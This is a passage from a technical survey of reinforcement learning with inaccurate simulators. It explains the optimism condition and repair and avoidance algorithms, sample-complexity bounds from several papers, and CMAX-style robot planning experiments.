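Nobody can check the condition from the simulator alone, because it depends on the simulator's errors, which the learner doesn't know. A designer can only try to make the simulator optimistic, by treating a passage as open or a grasp as possible whenever there is doubt. *CMAX++* (2020), a method for planning with inaccurate models under a similar assumption, acknowledges that designing an optimistic model can take extensive knowledge of the task. Relaxing the assumption further would require undirected exploration, which the simulator was supposed to make unnecessary.

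Jiang proves that the condition is sufficient and leaves open whether a weaker one would do. The condition also isn't sufficient for every way of collecting data. Suppose a simulator shows two gates, one real and one false. A learner that consults the simulator needs one real trial to tell which gate is real. But if engineers had recorded all the real trials before anyone looked at the simulator, they wouldn't have known which two segments to test and would have had to test nearly all of them.

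Jiang proves this for the noisy bandit by contradiction. Suppose a modest set of trials, recorded in advance, were enough to pick the best action whenever a simulator narrowed the choice to two. The learner could then invent a simulator for every pair of actions and reuse the same trials for all of them. The best action would win all its comparisons, and the number of trials would grow only with the logarithm of the number of actions. The bandit lower bound rules this out. Recorded data therefore can't replace trials that the learner chooses using the simulator, even when the simulator is good.

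Real simulators may have many incorrect pairs. A simulator with slightly too little friction, for example, is slightly wrong almost everywhere. Errors within the tolerance ξ don't count, but ξ has to be very small because errors add up over an episode. Jiang scales rewards so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 1. With a horizon of 100 and a permitted loss of 0.1, the repair guarantee uses a tolerance of one millionth.

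A looser definition of an incorrect pair helps a little. Jiang shows that a pair needs to count as incorrect only if its error changes the expected future value in one of the partly repaired models. Suppose each of an agent's K actions leads at random to one of two rooms, while the simulator always sends the agent to the same room. All K pairs have the wrong next-state distribution, but if the two rooms are equally valuable, none of these errors changes the expected future value, and the count falls from K to 0. Errors in friction usually do change it, so they still count.

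### When every transition is slightly wrong

A count of mistakes suits a simulator that is exact in most places and badly wrong in a few. For one that is slightly wrong everywhere, it makes more sense to limit the size of the errors. Feng, Yin and Yang (2019), in *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?*, assume that the learner knows a number β such that, for every state and action,

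Σ |P_sim(s′ | s, a) − P_real(s′ | s, a)| ≤ β,

where the sum runs over all next states s′. This sum is twice the total variation distance, so it can be as high as 2. The same β also limits the error in each reward.

The setting uses a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, instead of a fixed horizon. A reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times its size. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, a policy's value is between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Roughly, 1/(1 − γ) is how many steps ahead the agent looks.

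The method compares actions by their Q-values. The Q-value Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. One wrong transition can change a Q-value in two ways. It can change the immediate reward by at most β. It can also send the agent to the wrong next state, which costs at most βγ/(1 − γ). Together these come to at most β/(1 − γ). The error recurs at every later step, with later steps counting for less, which multiplies the total by at most another 1/(1 − γ). Hence

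|Q*_sim(s, a) − Q*_real(s, a)| ≤ β/(1 − γ)².

This is the discounted counterpart of the simulation lemma. Feng and colleagues use it to rule out actions before the learner takes a single real sample. Suppose that in some state, the simulator puts action a far below the best action. In reality, the best action could be worse by β/(1 − γ)², and a could be better by the same amount. If the simulated gap between them exceeds

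2β/(1 − γ)²,

a still can't be optimal in reality, and the learner can ignore it. The exact cut-off is slightly lower, by ε(1 − γ)/2, because a policy that is only nearly optimal will do.

With β = 0.01, the cut-off depends strongly on how far ahead the agent looks:

| Discount factor γ | Highest possible value | Cut-off 2β/(1 − γ)² | Cut-off as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
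| 0.95 | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 200% |

At γ = 0.9, the learner can discard every action whose simulated value is more than 2 below the best, which may be most of them. At γ = 0.99, the required gap is 200, but values can't exceed 100, so the learner can't discard any. Under this argument, the same simulator helps when only the next ten steps or so matter, but not when the task is ten times as long. The learner can discard actions only if β is below (1 − γ)/2. For a task that depends on the next 100 steps, that limit is 0.005, and if β is just below it, the learner can discard only actions that are close to worthless in the simulator.

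### How much data the remaining actions need

After discarding actions, the learner studies the rest with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Let n be the number of actions that remain, added up over all states. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner needs at most about

n / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

real samples to find a policy within ε of the best. Without a simulator, the formula is the same, but n is the number of all state-action pairs. Take 1,000 states with ten actions each, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1. Starting from scratch takes on the order of 10 million samples. If the simulator leaves three actions per state, it takes on the order of 3 million.

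At best, only one action remains in every state, and the simulator's policy is optimal in reality without any real data. At worst, all actions have the same simulated value, so none are eliminated and the learner needs as many samples as it would without a simulator. This happens at Jiang's solid wall, where every action has a simulated value of 0.

Feng and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same formula but a smaller cut-off, for small enough ε. In their hard example, each action starts one machine, which gives a reward of 1 at every step until it breaks down permanently. The actions differ only in how likely the machine is to keep running.

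Let γ = 0.95 and β = 0.01, and suppose the simulator gives two machines probabilities of 0.995 and 0.985 of running for another step. Their simulated values are then 18.3 and 15.6. But each probability may be off by 0.005, so both could really be 0.99. An action that looks 2.7 worse in the simulator may therefore be as good as the best one, or slightly better, and only real samples can show whether it is.

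So in this example the learner has to test any action up to 2.7 below the best, while the method described above tests actions up to 8 below. If no action falls between the two limits, the upper and lower bounds agree apart from logarithmic factors, and no other method could do much better. If many do, it remains unclear how many samples of those actions are necessary.

In a simulated sailing problem, an inaccurate model helped a learner early in training but not later. Feng and colleagues built two versions of the problem with β = 0.3. One learner started with the Q-values of the inaccurate version, and the other started from scratch. The informed learner did better at first, but both needed about the same number of samples to reach high rewards. The simulator helped the learner avoid plainly bad actions, which was the easy part. When high accuracy is required, choosing among nearly equal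 actions takes most of the data.

### Almost all or nothing

Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, found that a simulator close to the real environment doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of real data needed, even in episodes of fixed length. Suppose every transition in the simulator is within a total variation distance α of the real one. If α is at least 48ε/H², in some cases the learner still needs on the order of H³SA/ε² real samples, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The best methods that start from scratch need about as many.

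Together with the simulation lemma, this result leaves only a narrow range of accuracies in which a simulator might greatly reduce the need for real data without eliminating it. With one reward between 0 and 1 per step, the lemma limits the loss of the simulator's own policy to 2H²α. For a horizon of 100 and a permitted loss of 0.01, a simulator accurate to 5 parts in 10 million already gives a good enough policy, so the learner needs no real data. If the simulator is accurate only to 5 parts in 100,000, it may reduce the amount of real data needed by only a constant factor.

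This result is a worst case over simulators as well as real environments, so it doesn't contradict Feng and colleagues' bound, which depends on the particular simulator. A simulator with large gaps between good and bad actions can still save a lot of data.

Qu and colleagues recover a saving by excluding subtle errors. They assume that each pair is either exactly right or wrong by at least a known amount d, and that some policy reaches every pair with probability at least σ at some step. The learner first explores widely enough to find the incorrect pairs, then takes precise measurements only for those. The number of real samples is about

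H³m/ε² + H²S²A/(σd)²,

where m is the number of incorrect pairs. If 5% of the pairs are incorrect and ε is very small, the learner needs roughly 5% of the data it would need from scratch.

The second term is the amount of real data needed to find the errors. It doesn't depend on ε, but it grows with the number of states, and Jiang wanted to remove that dependence. In the wall example, an exhaustive search of this kind would find the gate, but only by testing the segments. Jiang's optimism condition avoids the search because the simulator's policies lead the learner to the errors that matter.

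On a grid with 16 states, the method learned the best policy from about a million real samples, faster than a standard algorithm that started from scratch. It performed almost as well when Qu and colleagues set d too high. These results are encouraging, but the grid is small enough to search completely.

### What the learner has to know

The results differ in what they assume about the learner's knowledge and its access to reality as much as in how they measure closeness.

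| Result | What the learner knows about the errors | Access to the real environment | What determines the amount of real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang, without optimism | Nothing about where they are | Whole trials | The number of states, in the worst case |
| Jiang, with optimism | Corrections never remove the simulator's optimism | Whole trials | The number of incorrect pairs |
| Feng and colleagues | None is larger than β | Any state and action, on request | The number of actions that remain |
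| Qu and colleagues | None is smaller than d | Whole trials | The number of incorrect pairs, plus a search |

Feng and colleagues give their learner a generative model of the real environment, which lets it sample from any state, but this isn't what makes their result possible. At Jiang's wall, a learner that could start in front of any segment would avoid the walk across the room, but it would still have to test the segments one by one. Feng and colleagues' lower bound also applies to learners that must run whole trials, because a learner that can sample from any state can always imitate one that can't.

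Knowing β makes the difference, though not at the wall, where the missing gate pushes β to its maximum of 2. If the learner knew that β was 0.01, it would know that no gate could be missing. To measure β from real data, however, the learner would have to sample every state and action, and it would then hardly need the simulator.

Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, show that a bandit learner needs some such knowledge to be sure of benefiting from old data. Without a useful limit on how far the old data differ from the current rewards, no method can be sure of beating a standard one that ignores the old data. Their method does beat the standard one when it is given such a limit.

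Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) extend this to full MDPs in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*. They object that real errors can be of any size, contrary to the assumption of Qu and colleagues. Their learner has data from the training environment and a separate limit on the error for each state-action pair. It makes two optimistic estimates of each action's value, one from real data alone and one from both kinds of data with an allowance for the error, and uses the lower of the two. If the training data are too unreliable, the allowance raises the second estimate above the first, so the learner uses the estimate from real data alone.

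In their bounds, old data help with an action only if the error is small compared with how much worse the action is than the best one. For a horizon of 20, the error must be somewhere between 400 and 8,000 times smaller than that difference, ignoring constants. The range is wide because the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of the horizon. As with Feng and colleagues' cut-off, the simulator is most useful for ruling out clearly bad actions, and the requirement gets much stricter as episodes get longer.

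Wu and colleagues also consider a learner that doesn't know the limits. It tries several guesses and gradually favours those that lead to more reward. This helps if the true errors are very small and there are plenty of training data. If the errors are large, the guarantee is worse than for a learner that never used the simulator.

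## Jiang's algorithm for repairing the simulator

If a simulator is optimistic and stays so after every correction, a policy that earns clearly less in reality than in the simulator must be running into one of its errors. Jiang's repair algorithm uses these shortfalls to find out which parts of the simulator to correct. The learner chooses a permitted loss ε and then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the best policy in the current model, which at first is the original simulator, and note its predicted value.
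2. Run that policy in reality for a fixed number of trials and average the total rewards.
3. If the average is at most 0.7ε below the prediction, stop and return the policy.
4. Otherwise, keep running the same policy. After every step, file the next state under the state and action that led to it. Continue until the file for one state-action pair contains a set number of next states, n.
5. For every pair with a full file, replace the simulator's next-state probabilities with the observed frequencies. Go back to step 1.

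The learner keeps its files from one round to the next, so the samples in a half-full file aren't wasted. It doesn't know which pairs are incorrect, so it also replaces the probabilities of correct pairs whose files are full. This does little harm, because with enough samples the observed frequencies are close to the real probabilities.

The test in step 3 detects only shortfalls. A policy passes if it does better than predicted, so the algorithm can leave an underestimate in the simulator permanently.

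### A run with three errors

In an example grid, a wall with four doorways separates a robot from a reward of 1. Each doorway has a raised sill, and if the robot gets stuck on it, the episode ends without a reward. The simulator is wrong about three of the doorways.

| Doorway | Chance of getting through in the simulator | Chance in reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 |
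| D | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The best real policy uses doorway C. The simulator is right about C, so its best value stays at 0.9 or above whichever errors the learner corrects, and the optimism condition holds. Let ε be 0.1, so that the learner stops when the measured value is at most 0.07 below the prediction. Suppose it uses 400 trials for each test and 100 next states for each repair. A typical run looks like this:

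| Round | Doorway | Predicted value | Measured value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.00 | 0.21 | The learner changes A to 0.19 |
| 2 | B | 0.95 | 0.29 | The learner changes B to 0.32 |
| 3 | C | 0.90 | 0.89 | The learner stops |

In the first round, the robot takes the same path to doorway A every time. After 100 further trials, the files for all the steps on that path are full, and the learner replaces their probabilities at once. The new probabilities for the steps across the floor are the same as the old ones, but the chance of getting through A drops from 1 to 0.19. Doorway B now looks best, and the same thing happens there.

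The whole run takes 1,400 trials, 1,200 for tests and 200 for repairs. The simulator is still wrong about doorway D, but correcting it would only raise D from 0.5 to 0.7, and C would still be better.

Whether the learner repairs an error also depends on ε. If the highest possible total reward is 1, the delivery robot's fast policy has a predicted value of 1 and a real value of 0.952. With ε = 0.1, this shortfall of 0.048 is acceptable, so the algorithm repairs nothing and returns the fast policy, which is only 0.038 worse than the best one. With ε = 0.05, the largest acceptable shortfall is 0.035, so the learner starts collecting data on fast driving.

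### Why a shortfall leads to a repair

Jiang's proof first shows that the learner stops only with a good policy. The policy may fall short of its predicted value by up to 0.7ε, and chance may put the measured value off by up to 0.1ε. The remaining inaccuracy in the model, including errors below the tolerance ξ, adds at most 0.2ε, for a total of at most ε.

The proof then shows that the learner can't go on for long without reaching an error. If it doesn't stop, the measured shortfall is more than 0.7ε, so the true one is at least 0.6ε. Pairs that the learner has already repaired, or that were right to begin with, can explain at most 0.5ε of this. Unrepaired errors must explain the rest. An episode's total reward is at most 1, so each visit to an error can account for at most 1. If p is the average number of visits to unrepaired errors per trial, then

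0.6ε ≤ V_model(π) − V_real(π) ≤ p + 0.5ε,

and p is at least 0.1ε. With ε = 0.1, the robot reaches an unrepaired error at least once every 100 trials on average. This is a worst case, and in the doorway example it happens on every trial until the learner stops looking.

A round can end because the file for a correct pair fills up first, but any next states from incorrect pairs stay on file and count towards later repairs. With m incorrect pairs, the learner needs at most mn visits to them, which takes about 10mn/ε trials.

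### Why the number of states drops out

The number of next states needed for a repair, n, could still depend on the size of the environment. If a step can lead to any of a million states, estimating the probability of each one takes a huge number of samples. Jiang avoids this because the planner only needs the average future value,

Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. If V is a fixed function with values between 0 and 1, about 18,400 samples are enough to estimate this average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. It makes no difference whether there are ten possible next states or ten billion, just as an opinion poll doesn't need a larger sample in a larger country.

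However, V changes during the algorithm, because each repair can change the best policy and so the future values. The proof therefore requires the estimate to be accurate for the best value function of every partly repaired model. There are at most 2^m such models, since each of the m errors is either corrected or not.

A standard inequality gives the number of samples needed to estimate K averages to within t, with a probability of at most δ that any of them is off by more:

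n = ln(2K/δ) / (2t²).

The logarithm keeps the number of samples manageable even when there are many models. Going from 10 errors to 20 raises the number of value functions from 1,024 to more than a million, but the number of samples the learner needs rises only from about 53,100 to about 87,800. The number of samples grows roughly in proportion to m, and the formula doesn't include the number of states.

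The proof considers only the state-action pairs that the robot meets during its trials. If it required accurate estimates for every pair, it would have to allow for a bad estimate at any of them, which would add the logarithm of the number of pairs and so make the result depend on the number of states.

### How the number of trials grows

Under the optimism condition, the algorithm returns a policy within ε of the best real value with probability at least 1 − δ. If the condition fails, the guarantee is relative to the lowest best value among the partly repaired models. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of real trials is at most about

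m(m + ln(1/δ)) H⁴/ε³.

If m is large compared with ln(1/δ), the total number of samples grows roughly as m²H⁴/ε³. One factor of m comes from the number of repairs and the other from the number of samples for each repair.

| Incorrect pairs | Horizon | ε | Trials compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.05 | 8 |
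| 20 | 20 | 0.1 | 64 |

Jiang calls the factor H⁴ "unreasonably high". It arises because the learner's model contains observed frequencies, which depend on chance, so its value function isn't exactly one of the 2^m functions. The proof instead uses the value function of a partly repaired model, and small errors then build up over the episode twice. To keep the total small enough, each estimate must be accurate to ε/(10H²). Doubling the horizon makes this tolerance four times smaller, so the algorithm needs 16 times as many samples.

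A longer horizon can also increase the number of errors, because Jiang's proof treats the same place at different time steps as different states. The delivery robot's single error counts 100 times in a 100-step episode. For errors like this, doubling the horizon also doubles m, and the bound rises by a factor of 64.

The constants in the guarantee are very large. For three errors, a horizon of 10, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formulas in the proof require about two billion next states for each repair and allow for about 29 trillion trials, whereas the doorway example needed 100 next states for each repair and 1,400 trials. The guarantee describes how the number of trials grows in the worst case and is not suitable for planning an experiment.

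Even without the constants, the bound beats learning from scratch only in very large environments. On the same reward scale, the rate that Qu and colleagues give for learning from scratch is about SA/ε² trials, where SA is the number of state-action pairs. Repair has the smaller bound if

SA > m²H⁴/ε.

For ten errors, a horizon of 10 and ε = 0.1, the environment must have more than 10 million state-action pairs. With a horizon of 100, it must have more than 100 billion.

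### Why trials and computation must alternate

In the doorway example, the simulator determined which doorway the robot tested next. Adding 296 doorways that all look worse than C in the simulator would not change the run, but recording 100 attempts at each of the 300 doorways in advance would take 30,000 trials.

Jiang proves that this difference is unavoidable in general. Even under the optimism condition, no algorithm that collects its data without using the simulator can guarantee a near-optimal policy with probability 2/3 from a number of trials polynomial in m, H and 1/ε.

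The proof is the argument by contradiction about the noisy bandit. To make the comparisons between all pairs of actions reliable at once, the learner takes a majority vote over 18 ln(3A) independent datasets, where A is the number of actions. The size of each dataset doesn't depend on A. Going from 1,000 actions to a million raises the number of datasets from 145 to 269, while the bandit lower bound rises a thousandfold.

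Recordings can still help by filling some of the files before the first round. The theorem rules out only learners that never alternate. The repair algorithm may need many rounds, and Jiang leaves open whether a small fixed number would be enough. Proving that it wouldn't be is difficult partly because a learner could copy the whole simulator into memory in the first round and consult it later.

### What the algorithm takes for granted

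The guarantee is useful only if a huge environment has few errors, which Jiang acknowledges can be unrealistic. In a continuous environment, a robot hardly ever returns to exactly the same state, so no file would fill up. An engineer could divide the states into cells and treat each as one state, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The positions and speeds of six joints make 12 dimensions, and ten divisions of each give a trillion cells. If the simulator is wrong about the friction in one joint, it may be wrong in most of them. A learned simulator can generalise between nearby states, as in Dann and colleagues' test of an agent that has to pass through a windy gap in a wall, but Jiang's guarantee doesn't cover this.

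The learner must also know roughly how many errors there are, because n depends on m. If the designer sets m too low, the repairs may be inaccurate, and setting it too high wastes trials.

The algorithm also requires a simulator that can be edited. A physics simulator usually computes the next state from forces and masses, and has no table of probabilities to overwrite. Jiang concedes that arbitrary changes are "seldom possible" in a sophisticated simulator, and offers a second algorithm that penalises incorrect pairs instead of repairing them.

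The planner has to find the best policy in every version of the model. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Partial Dynamics Knowledge* (Alharbi, Roozbehani and Dahleh, 2023) criticises the algorithm as computationally intensive for this reason. Jiang suggests tree search or deep reinforcement learning as an approximation, but an approximate planner can make the algorithm stop too early. Suppose training in the doorway simulator gets stuck on a policy that uses doorway D. The policy's predicted value is 0.5 and its real value is 0.7, so it passes the test in the first round and the algorithm stops, although doorway C would have earned 0.9.

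Finally, the robot must be able to repeat the task many times and survive its mistakes. In the doorway example, it gets stuck in about 790 of the 1,400 trials, whereas the best policy would have got stuck in about 140. Sample complexity counts every trial equally, even one that wrecks the robot. Optimism makes such trials more likely, because a designer who treats every doubtful manoeuvre as possible gives the learner a reason to try it. The algorithm also can't be used if it can't run experiments in the test environment.

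### When the simulator isn't optimistic

*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar loop without the optimism condition. An operator uses a simulator to run many units, such as shops or vending machines, and keeps recalibrating the simulator with the results of the current policy. If a shop orders the usual amount and sells out, the operator doesn't learn whether a larger order would have sold too. The recalibrated simulator can then keep recommending the old order even if demand has grown.

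Jiang's learner also collects data only from the policy that its current model recommends. It tries new actions because its optimistic model overrates some of them until the learner has tested them. In the shop, the model's error is an underestimate, so the learner never sees a result worse than predicted that would expose the error. Parikh and colleagues prove that when conditions change only for an action that the policy never takes, the accumulated loss can grow with the square of the time the system runs.

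The operator can find such errors only by sometimes taking actions that the simulator doesn't recommend. If nothing has changed and those actions are worse, every attempt loses money. Parikh and colleagues therefore propose a budget for these losses and a randomised experiment on a sample of units, while the rest follow the current policy. The simulator estimates the losses, so the budget limits the real loss if the system hasn't changed since calibration. Unrestricted exploration on all units has no such limit and can end in bankruptcy.

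They compared these approaches in a simulated fleet of vending machines. When stocking mistakes were cheap, no approach beat the original simulator's policy by more than a few percent. When mistakes were expensive, recalibrating from ordinary sales did best if demand had shifted at only a few machines, and experiments did best in most cases if it had shifted at many. So deliberate experiments may be worth their cost to an operator who can't make a simulator optimistic, but only if enough is likely to have changed.

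### Extensions and tighter bounds

Jiang doesn't test the algorithm in experiments, but points to Ha and Yamane's (2015) similar procedure for linear control problems, which gave promising results but had no guarantee. Later theory relaxes several of Jiang's assumptions, usually by adding others.

In *Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning using Linearly Combined Model Ensembles*, Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2019) give the learner K simulators, all of which may be wrong. They assume that some weighted mixture of the simulators matches reality, with weights that may differ between d known regions of the environment. For example, one simulator might be accurate for dry floors and another for wet ones, and the learner has to find out which rooms are wet.

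In each round, the learner considers all the weights that fit its data so far and picks those that promise the highest value. The true weights are still among the candidates, with high probability, so the prediction is at least as high as the best real value. The learner therefore produces the optimism itself. It then runs the policy and, as in Jiang's algorithm, either stops or learns from the shortfall, this time by ruling out weights. The number of trials is at most about

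d³K²H²/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors, and again doesn't depend on the number of states.

The mixture has to be very accurate. For two simulators, four regions and a horizon of 10, a discrepancy of 0.001 between the best mixture and reality can take away about 0.1 of the total reward. Modi and colleagues also know of no efficient way to find the most optimistic weights, even in a finite environment.

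Alharbi and colleagues replace the small number of errors with an assumption about how randomness enters the environment. The next state is

s′ = f(s, a) + w,

where the learner knows f at least approximately and w is a random disturbance that doesn't depend on the state or action. If a shop should have 30 items after a delivery but has 18 at the end of the day, the demand was 12. The learner can then work out what would have been left after any other order, so one real step gives information about every state and action. The number of trials needed grows only logarithmically with their number. The approximation of f may be slightly wrong everywhere, which would defeat Jiang's error count, but the policy then has a lasting loss proportional to that error. The trick also fails when the shop sells out, because the demand is then unknown.

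Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, count errors in predicted values instead of transitions. Their learner starts with predictions of the optimal Q-values. Under a condition they call distillation, the bound on its accumulated loss depends on the state-action pairs whose predictions are grossly wrong rather than on all pairs. Even with arbitrary predictions, its average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Liu, Misra and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Sample-Efficient RL with Side Information about Latent Dynamics*, drop the requirement that the learner observes the state directly. Their robot navigates a building by camera, and its simulator is little more than a floor plan.

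Jiang suspected that the bound was too high. Concentrating on the states that matter most might remove one factor of 1/ε, and waiting to repair several pairs at once might reduce the dependence on m. The main term in Qu and colleagues' bound is already lower, but their method also has to search for the errors. When data from several simulators are available, that term includes only the pairs that all the simulators get wrong.

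In *Transition Transfer Q-Learning for Composite Markov Decision Processes*, Chai, Chen and Yang (2025) seem to avoid the search. They describe transitions by a matrix that links features of a state and action to features of the next state, and assume that the training and test matrices differ in only e entries. With enough training data, the total loss over N real episodes is at most about √(eH⁵N), so the number of episodes needed for a given average loss grows only in proportion to e.

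This doesn't contradict Jiang's result that one error can make a simulator useless, because the bound also contains constants that depend on the features. If every state has its own feature, as in a plain table of transitions, one of these constants is the square root of the number of states, and the number of episodes grows in proportion to the number of states. The saving depends on many states sharing features, so that what the robot learns in one place applies elsewhere.

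## Avoiding the transitions a simulator gets wrong

Few physics simulators can be edited in the way the repair algorithm requires. Jiang's second algorithm needs little more than the ability to stop the simulator, which anyone who can run it has. Once the learner has found an incorrect state-action pair, it ends every simulated episode that reaches the pair. An episode that ends early earns zero reward from then on, the lowest amount possible because rewards are never negative. The planner therefore looks for policies that avoid the pair.

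### Closing off a pair

The algorithm begins like the repair algorithm, except that the learner stops if the average total reward is at most 0.8ε, rather than 0.7ε, below the prediction.

The main difference from repairing is that the learner runs a check before it closes off a pair, because closing off a correct pair could ruin a good plan, while repairing one does little harm. Once it has recorded the required number of next states for the pair, the learner compares the average future value that the simulator predicts with the average over those recorded states. It closes off the pair only if the two averages differ by more than 1.5 times the tolerance ξ, even if the pair turned out better than predicted.

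Closing off a pair lowers the value of the states that lead to it, which can change the result of earlier comparisons. The learner therefore rechecks its full files from the last time step back to the first, updating the values as it goes.

With m incorrect pairs, the number of real trials is at most about

m(m + ln(1/δ)) H²/ε³,

up to logarithmic factors, whereas the bound for repair contains H⁴. The second algorithm puts no observed frequencies into the model. A pair is either open or closed, so with high probability the learner's model is exactly one of 2^m possible models, and small errors build up over the episode once instead of twice.

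Doubling the horizon now multiplies the bound by 4 instead of 16. The tolerance also rises, from 0.000001 to 0.0002 for a horizon of 100 and a permitted loss of 0.1, so fewer state-action pairs count as incorrect. With ten errors, the bound beats learning from scratch in environments with more than 10 million pairs, while the threshold for repair is 100 billion.

### The price of avoidance

The lower number of trials comes with a weaker promise. The learner's policy comes within ε of

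min over X of V*(M∖X),

where M∖X is the simulator with the pairs in X closed off, and X can be any subset of the incorrect pairs. This benchmark is never higher than the one for repair, because ending an episode is never better than letting it continue as it would in reality.

Sometimes the difference is negligible. Closing off fast driving, for example, would cost the delivery robot only 0.05 points.

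In other cases, avoiding these transitions makes the robot perform worse. Suppose a wall has two doorways. The simulator shows the first as always passable, but the robot gets through only 80% of the time. The second works 60% of the time, which the simulator models correctly. If the simulator is corrected, the robot keeps using the first doorway, but if the inaccurate transition is penalized instead, the robot switches to the second and succeeds less often than it did before it found the error.

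Jiang gives an extreme case in which the simulator puts the only gate in the right place but wrongly has the agent jump from the gate straight to the reward. Closing off that step blocks the only route, so the benchmark is 0. The learner may still succeed, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any reward. The guarantee for repair is unaffected.

### Reaching the goal without starting again

Jiang's learner returns to the start after every trial. A robot that drops behind schedule halfway through a task usually has to carry on from where it is. Vemula, Oza and colleagues (2020), in *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees*, adapt the idea to this situation with a method called CMAX. The robot has to reach a goal at the lowest total cost, where each step costs at most 1. It repeats four steps:

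1. Plan a route to the goal in the simulator.
2. Carry out the first action.
3. Compare the result with the simulator's prediction.
4. If they differ, raise the cost of that action in that state to |S|, the number of states.

The simulator's predictions never change. A route that visits no state twice has a total cost of at most about |S|, so the planner tries all other routes before it returns to a penalised transition.

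The method assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, so one mismatch proves that the simulator is wrong about that transition. Learning the correct result can take more data. Vemula and colleagues estimate that it takes at least N observations of a transition in the worst case, where N is the number of dimensions in the state space.

CMAX also assumes that, at every moment, some route to the goal avoids all the errors found so far. The robot then arrives within |S|² steps. If the planner searches the whole state space before each action, the limit falls to

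|S|(m + 1).

Between two discoveries, the robot follows a shortest route without repeating a state, so it takes at most |S| steps. It can make at most m discoveries. On a grid with 10,000 cells and ten errors, the limit is 110,000 steps instead of 100 million. In practice the robot has to act quickly, so the planner examines only a few states before each action and uses stored estimates of the remaining cost beyond them.

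A robot with many joints has too many states to discover its errors one at a time. If each of seven joints has ten positions, the arm has ten million states. CMAX therefore places a sphere around every error it finds and penalises the same action everywhere inside the sphere. If C spheres are enough to cover all the errors, C replaces m in the limit. The required route must also stay at least one radius away from every known error. A large radius can block good routes, while a small one leaves the robot with too many errors to find, so an engineer has to tune the radius for each task.

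### Pushing, lifting and sliding

In a simulated test, a gripper had to push a box to a goal around obstacles that were missing from its model. Each method had 20 trials of up to 1,000 steps. Two of the competing methods learned to correct the model by predicting the difference between the modelled and actual next state, one with a neural network and the other by averaging nearby observations. Q-learning estimated the value of each action from experience and used the model only for its initial estimates.

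| Method | Success without obstacles | Success with obstacles | Average steps with obstacles, successful trials only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMAX | 90% | 80% | 192 |
| Correction from nearby observations | 95% | 50% | 533 |
| Correction from a neural network | 90% | 15% | 348 |
| Q-learning | 90% | 45% | 441 |
| Planner with the correct model | 90% | 85% | 364 |

CMAX did almost as well as a planner given the obstacles' locations. It took fewer steps only because every method started with cost estimates for a table without obstacles, and the planner with the correct model needed many steps to revise them. The gap between 16 successes and 10 could be partly due to chance, but the gap between 16 and 3 is too large to be chance.

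The task also suits CMAX particularly well because the obstacle missing from the model is something the robot should avoid anyway. Planning with a perfectly corrected model would produce much the same route as CMAX.

The same is true of two tests on a PR2, a research robot with two arms. In the first, the arm had to carry a dumbbell past a box. Its model treated the dumbbell as light, and the planned route went over the box. When the arm reached the limit of its strength, CMAX penalised lifting at that height, and the robot took the dumbbell behind the box instead. It needed 36 steps and 25.8 seconds, compared with 26 steps and 22.8 seconds for a light wooden block.

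In the second test, Vemula and colleagues disabled a shoulder joint without changing the model. The robot found that commands to the joint had no effect and reached the goal with its other joints, in 13 steps instead of 10. CMAX solved all ten random tasks in a simulated version of the test. A planner that corrected its model one transition at a time solved three, because it couldn't apply what it learned to nearby states.

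Leaving ice out of the model is a different kind of error, because sliding isn't necessarily bad. On a 100-by-100 grid, a robot that moved left or right on ice slid two cells instead of the one cell in its model. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal.

| Method | No ice | 40% ice | 80% ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMAX | 78 | 231 | 2,869 |
| Planner that corrects its model | 78 | 219 | 2,185 |
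| Q-learning | 3,914 | 1,220 | 996 |

The model here is a simple table, and one slide is enough to correct an entry. CMAX detects the same errors but then avoids the slides instead of using them. At 40% ice, avoiding them makes hardly any difference. At 80%, Q-learning needs only about a third as many steps as CMAX, because most of the model's predictions about sideways moves are wrong.

### When every route crosses an error

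CMAX can fail completely if the robot cannot avoid the model's errors. Vemula and colleagues give the example of a door whose spring is missing from the model. Every push on the door has an unexpected result, so CMAX penalises every push.

The follow-up paper, *CMAX++*, describes a robot that has to repeatedly lift a heavy object onto a taller table. On the first attempt, CMAX usually finds some way to lift the object. But each attempt adds penalties for lifting, until the planner tries to do the task without lifting.

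CMAX++ remembers what happened instead of just adding a penalty. When an action a in state s turns out to be wrongly modelled, the robot stores

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + V(s′),

where c is the cost of the action, s′ is the state that the robot actually reached, and V is the estimated cost from there to the goal. When the planner's search arrives at this transition, it stops simulating and uses the stored Q-value for the rest of the route.

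Suppose crossing a patch of ice costs 1 and leaves the robot in a state with a remaining cost of 6, so the stored value is 7. If a detour costs 12, CMAX++ crosses the ice, while CMAX takes the detour. If there is no detour, CMAX++ still has a route across the ice.

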